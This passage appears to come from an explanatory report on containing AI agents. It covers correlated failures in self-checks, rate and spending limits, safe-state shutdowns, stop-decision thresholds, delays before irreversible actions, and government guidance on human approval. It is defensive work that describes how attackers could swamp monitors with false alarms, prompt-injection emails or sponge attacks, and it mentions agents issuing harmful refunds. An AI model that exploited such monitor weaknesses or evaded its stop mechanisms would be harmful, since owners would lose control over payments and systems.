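Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful and the check misses 5% of harmful examples from other sources. If the agent's harmful actions and the check's misses were independent, 0.1% of all actions would be harmful and escape the check. If the real figure is 0.4%, ρ is 4 and the check misses 20% of this agent's harmful actions. AIR uses the agent's own model for its checks, so its ρ could be well above 1. Xiao and colleagues' tests included phishing emails and deceptive text, but not an attacker who adapted to AIR.

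### Rate and spending limits

An envelope also needs limits on totals. Baek and colleagues warn that operations an agent is allowed to perform individually can combine into something nobody authorised. For example, the building firm's £2,000 limit on each payment would still allow 20 payments of £1,900, a total of £38,000.

A common way to limit the rate is the *token bucket*, in which the tokens are permits and have nothing to do with a model's text. The bucket holds at most b permits, each action uses one, and software adds new ones at a rate r. In a time t, the agent can therefore take at most

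b + r × t

actions. If the refund agent starts with 10 permits and gets six more an hour, it can make 11 refunds in the 11 minutes before the engineer stops it. At £40 each, the shop loses £440 instead of £2,640.

If nobody responds for 10 hours, a limit of seven £40 refunds an hour still allows 70 refunds, or £2,800. A rate limit only slows the damage, so an unattended agent also needs a cap on the total. A nightly cap of £600 would stop it after 15 refunds, however late help arrived. On a busy night, though, customers with genuine claims would have to wait until morning.

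An agent's computing budget also needs a limit, because an agent stuck in a loop can call a paid model thousands of times without touching a customer's account.

### Stopping in a safe state

An automatic stop is useful only if it leaves the system in a condition it can stay in until somebody arrives, which engineers call a *safe state*. The building firm can reach one by revoking only the agent's payment key.

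If the software stops the agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay again after a restart. To prevent this, the software could let a pending payment finish before stopping the agent, or attach a unique reference to every payment so the bank can reject a duplicate. The software must also be able to stop the agent without the model's cooperation, by revoking its credentials or ending its process. Ghanem recommends measuring how long this takes in regular drills. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 did not stop the tests, so the owner also needs to decide in advance which signals trigger a stop.

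Stopping an agent sometimes does more harm than letting it continue. If an agent that controls a cold store shuts down, the food could spoil. If an agent is blocking an attack on a website and its blocks disappear when it shuts down, the attackers could get in. An agent that stops halfway through a move to a new server may leave neither the old system nor the new one working.

Whether to stop on an uncertain alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

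p > C / (C + L).

If holding the building firm's payments overnight costs £100 in late fees and a fraudulent invoice would cost £1,840, the firm should hold payments on any alarm with more than about a 5% chance of being real. The cold store's owner would have to be almost 98% sure of a fault before shutting the agent down, if the fault would waste £500 of electricity and a shutdown would spoil £20,000 of food. If an ordinary thermostat takes over when the agent stops, a needless stop might waste only £20 of energy, and the threshold falls to about 4%. Software can therefore act on much weaker evidence when the system has a good safe state.

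### When nothing can be undone

Stopping the agent does not reverse a payment it has sent or make a leaked medical history private again. Restoring from backup can also fail because ransomware groups now delete backups, as Kutscher reports.

An owner can sometimes delay an irreversible action so that there is time to cancel it, as Railway did with deletions. If the building firm's bank accepts payments at night but sends them at 10 a.m., someone who arrives at 9 a.m. has an hour to cancel a wrong one. An email to an outside address could wait 30 minutes while a separate program checks the attachments. A delay protects the owner only if a person or program checks the action before it goes through, and it also holds up urgent messages.

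A serious action that the owner can neither delay nor reverse has to stay outside the envelope.

### The joint government guidance

In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

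The guidance also supports much of the automation described above. It calls for rate limits, a way to return to known good behaviour, and software that automatically cuts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, so work running unattended overnight would wait until morning.

Ghanem argues that a general requirement for human approval is too strict. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, software had to find and repair security flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real programs. These conditions favoured autonomy, because a test can catch a bad repair before it is used.

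Ghanem also expects people to miss more when they must approve every action than when they carefully review a sample. This hypothesis has not been tested directly, but it is plausible because testers became less vigilant during the Claude Code experiment. If it is correct, the agencies' rule can work only when requests for approval are rare.

Both positions hold that a person should approve serious, irreversible actions. They differ more over actions that are serious but reversible. Suppose an intruder is copying customer data from a company's main server at 3 a.m., and a defensive agent could disconnect the server. The guidance lists system resets as needing human approval, and disconnecting the server would probably count as high-impact too. Ghanem would let the agent act alone if the company has tested a way to reconnect the server automatically. Ghanem's position is stronger here, since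 a few hours offline do limited damage and the data theft can't be undone. The agencies' caution is better justified for the building firm's payments, because the supplier can wait and the money may not be recoverable.

Neither document reports an experiment testing its recommendations. Ghanem lets each organisation decide what counts as a low or high consequence, and the agencies do not define "low-risk" precisely. Under either approach, a company that wanted to automate a task could therefore rate its risk or consequence too low.

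### Stops that an attacker can trigger

An automatic stop gives attackers a new way to disrupt an agent's work. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists using up an agent's quotas and running up its owner's bill among attackers' goals. The joint guidance describes "sponge" attacks, which make a system waste computing power or calls to outside services. A spending limit caps the bill, but an attacker who deliberately reaches it also stops the agent's legitimate work.

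Anyone can send the building firm an email that looks like a prompt injection. If one such email triggered a hold on all payments until morning, a stranger could delay every supplier's money each night for free. An attacker might also set off the alarm on a defensive agent just before the real attack. With AIR, a staged incident might lead the agent to write a new rule that blocks ordinary work.

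False alarms also weaken the case for stopping. With the costs above, the firm should stop if more than about 5% of alarms are real. If an attacker produces 20 false alarms for every real one, only 4.8% of alarms are real, and on average the firm would do better to ignore them. The attacker could then send the fraudulent invoice.

Narrower stops make this harder. The firm could hold only the invoice that came with a suspicious email, and hold all payments only when the agent tries something forbidden, such as paying an unregistered account. Separate limits for each sender would prevent one person from using up the whole night's budget. But a forger who writes in the timber merchant's name could still delay payments to the merchant.

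The software could also lift a stop after an hour so that a false alarm does not keep the agent stopped all night, but this gives a real attacker another attempt every hour. A limit of two automatic restarts would allow at most three attempts before the agent stayed stopped until someone arrived. For payments, the delay is usually better than the theft. A defensive agent may have to keep running in a reduced form, with its existing blocks in place, because stopping it completely could be what the attacker wants.
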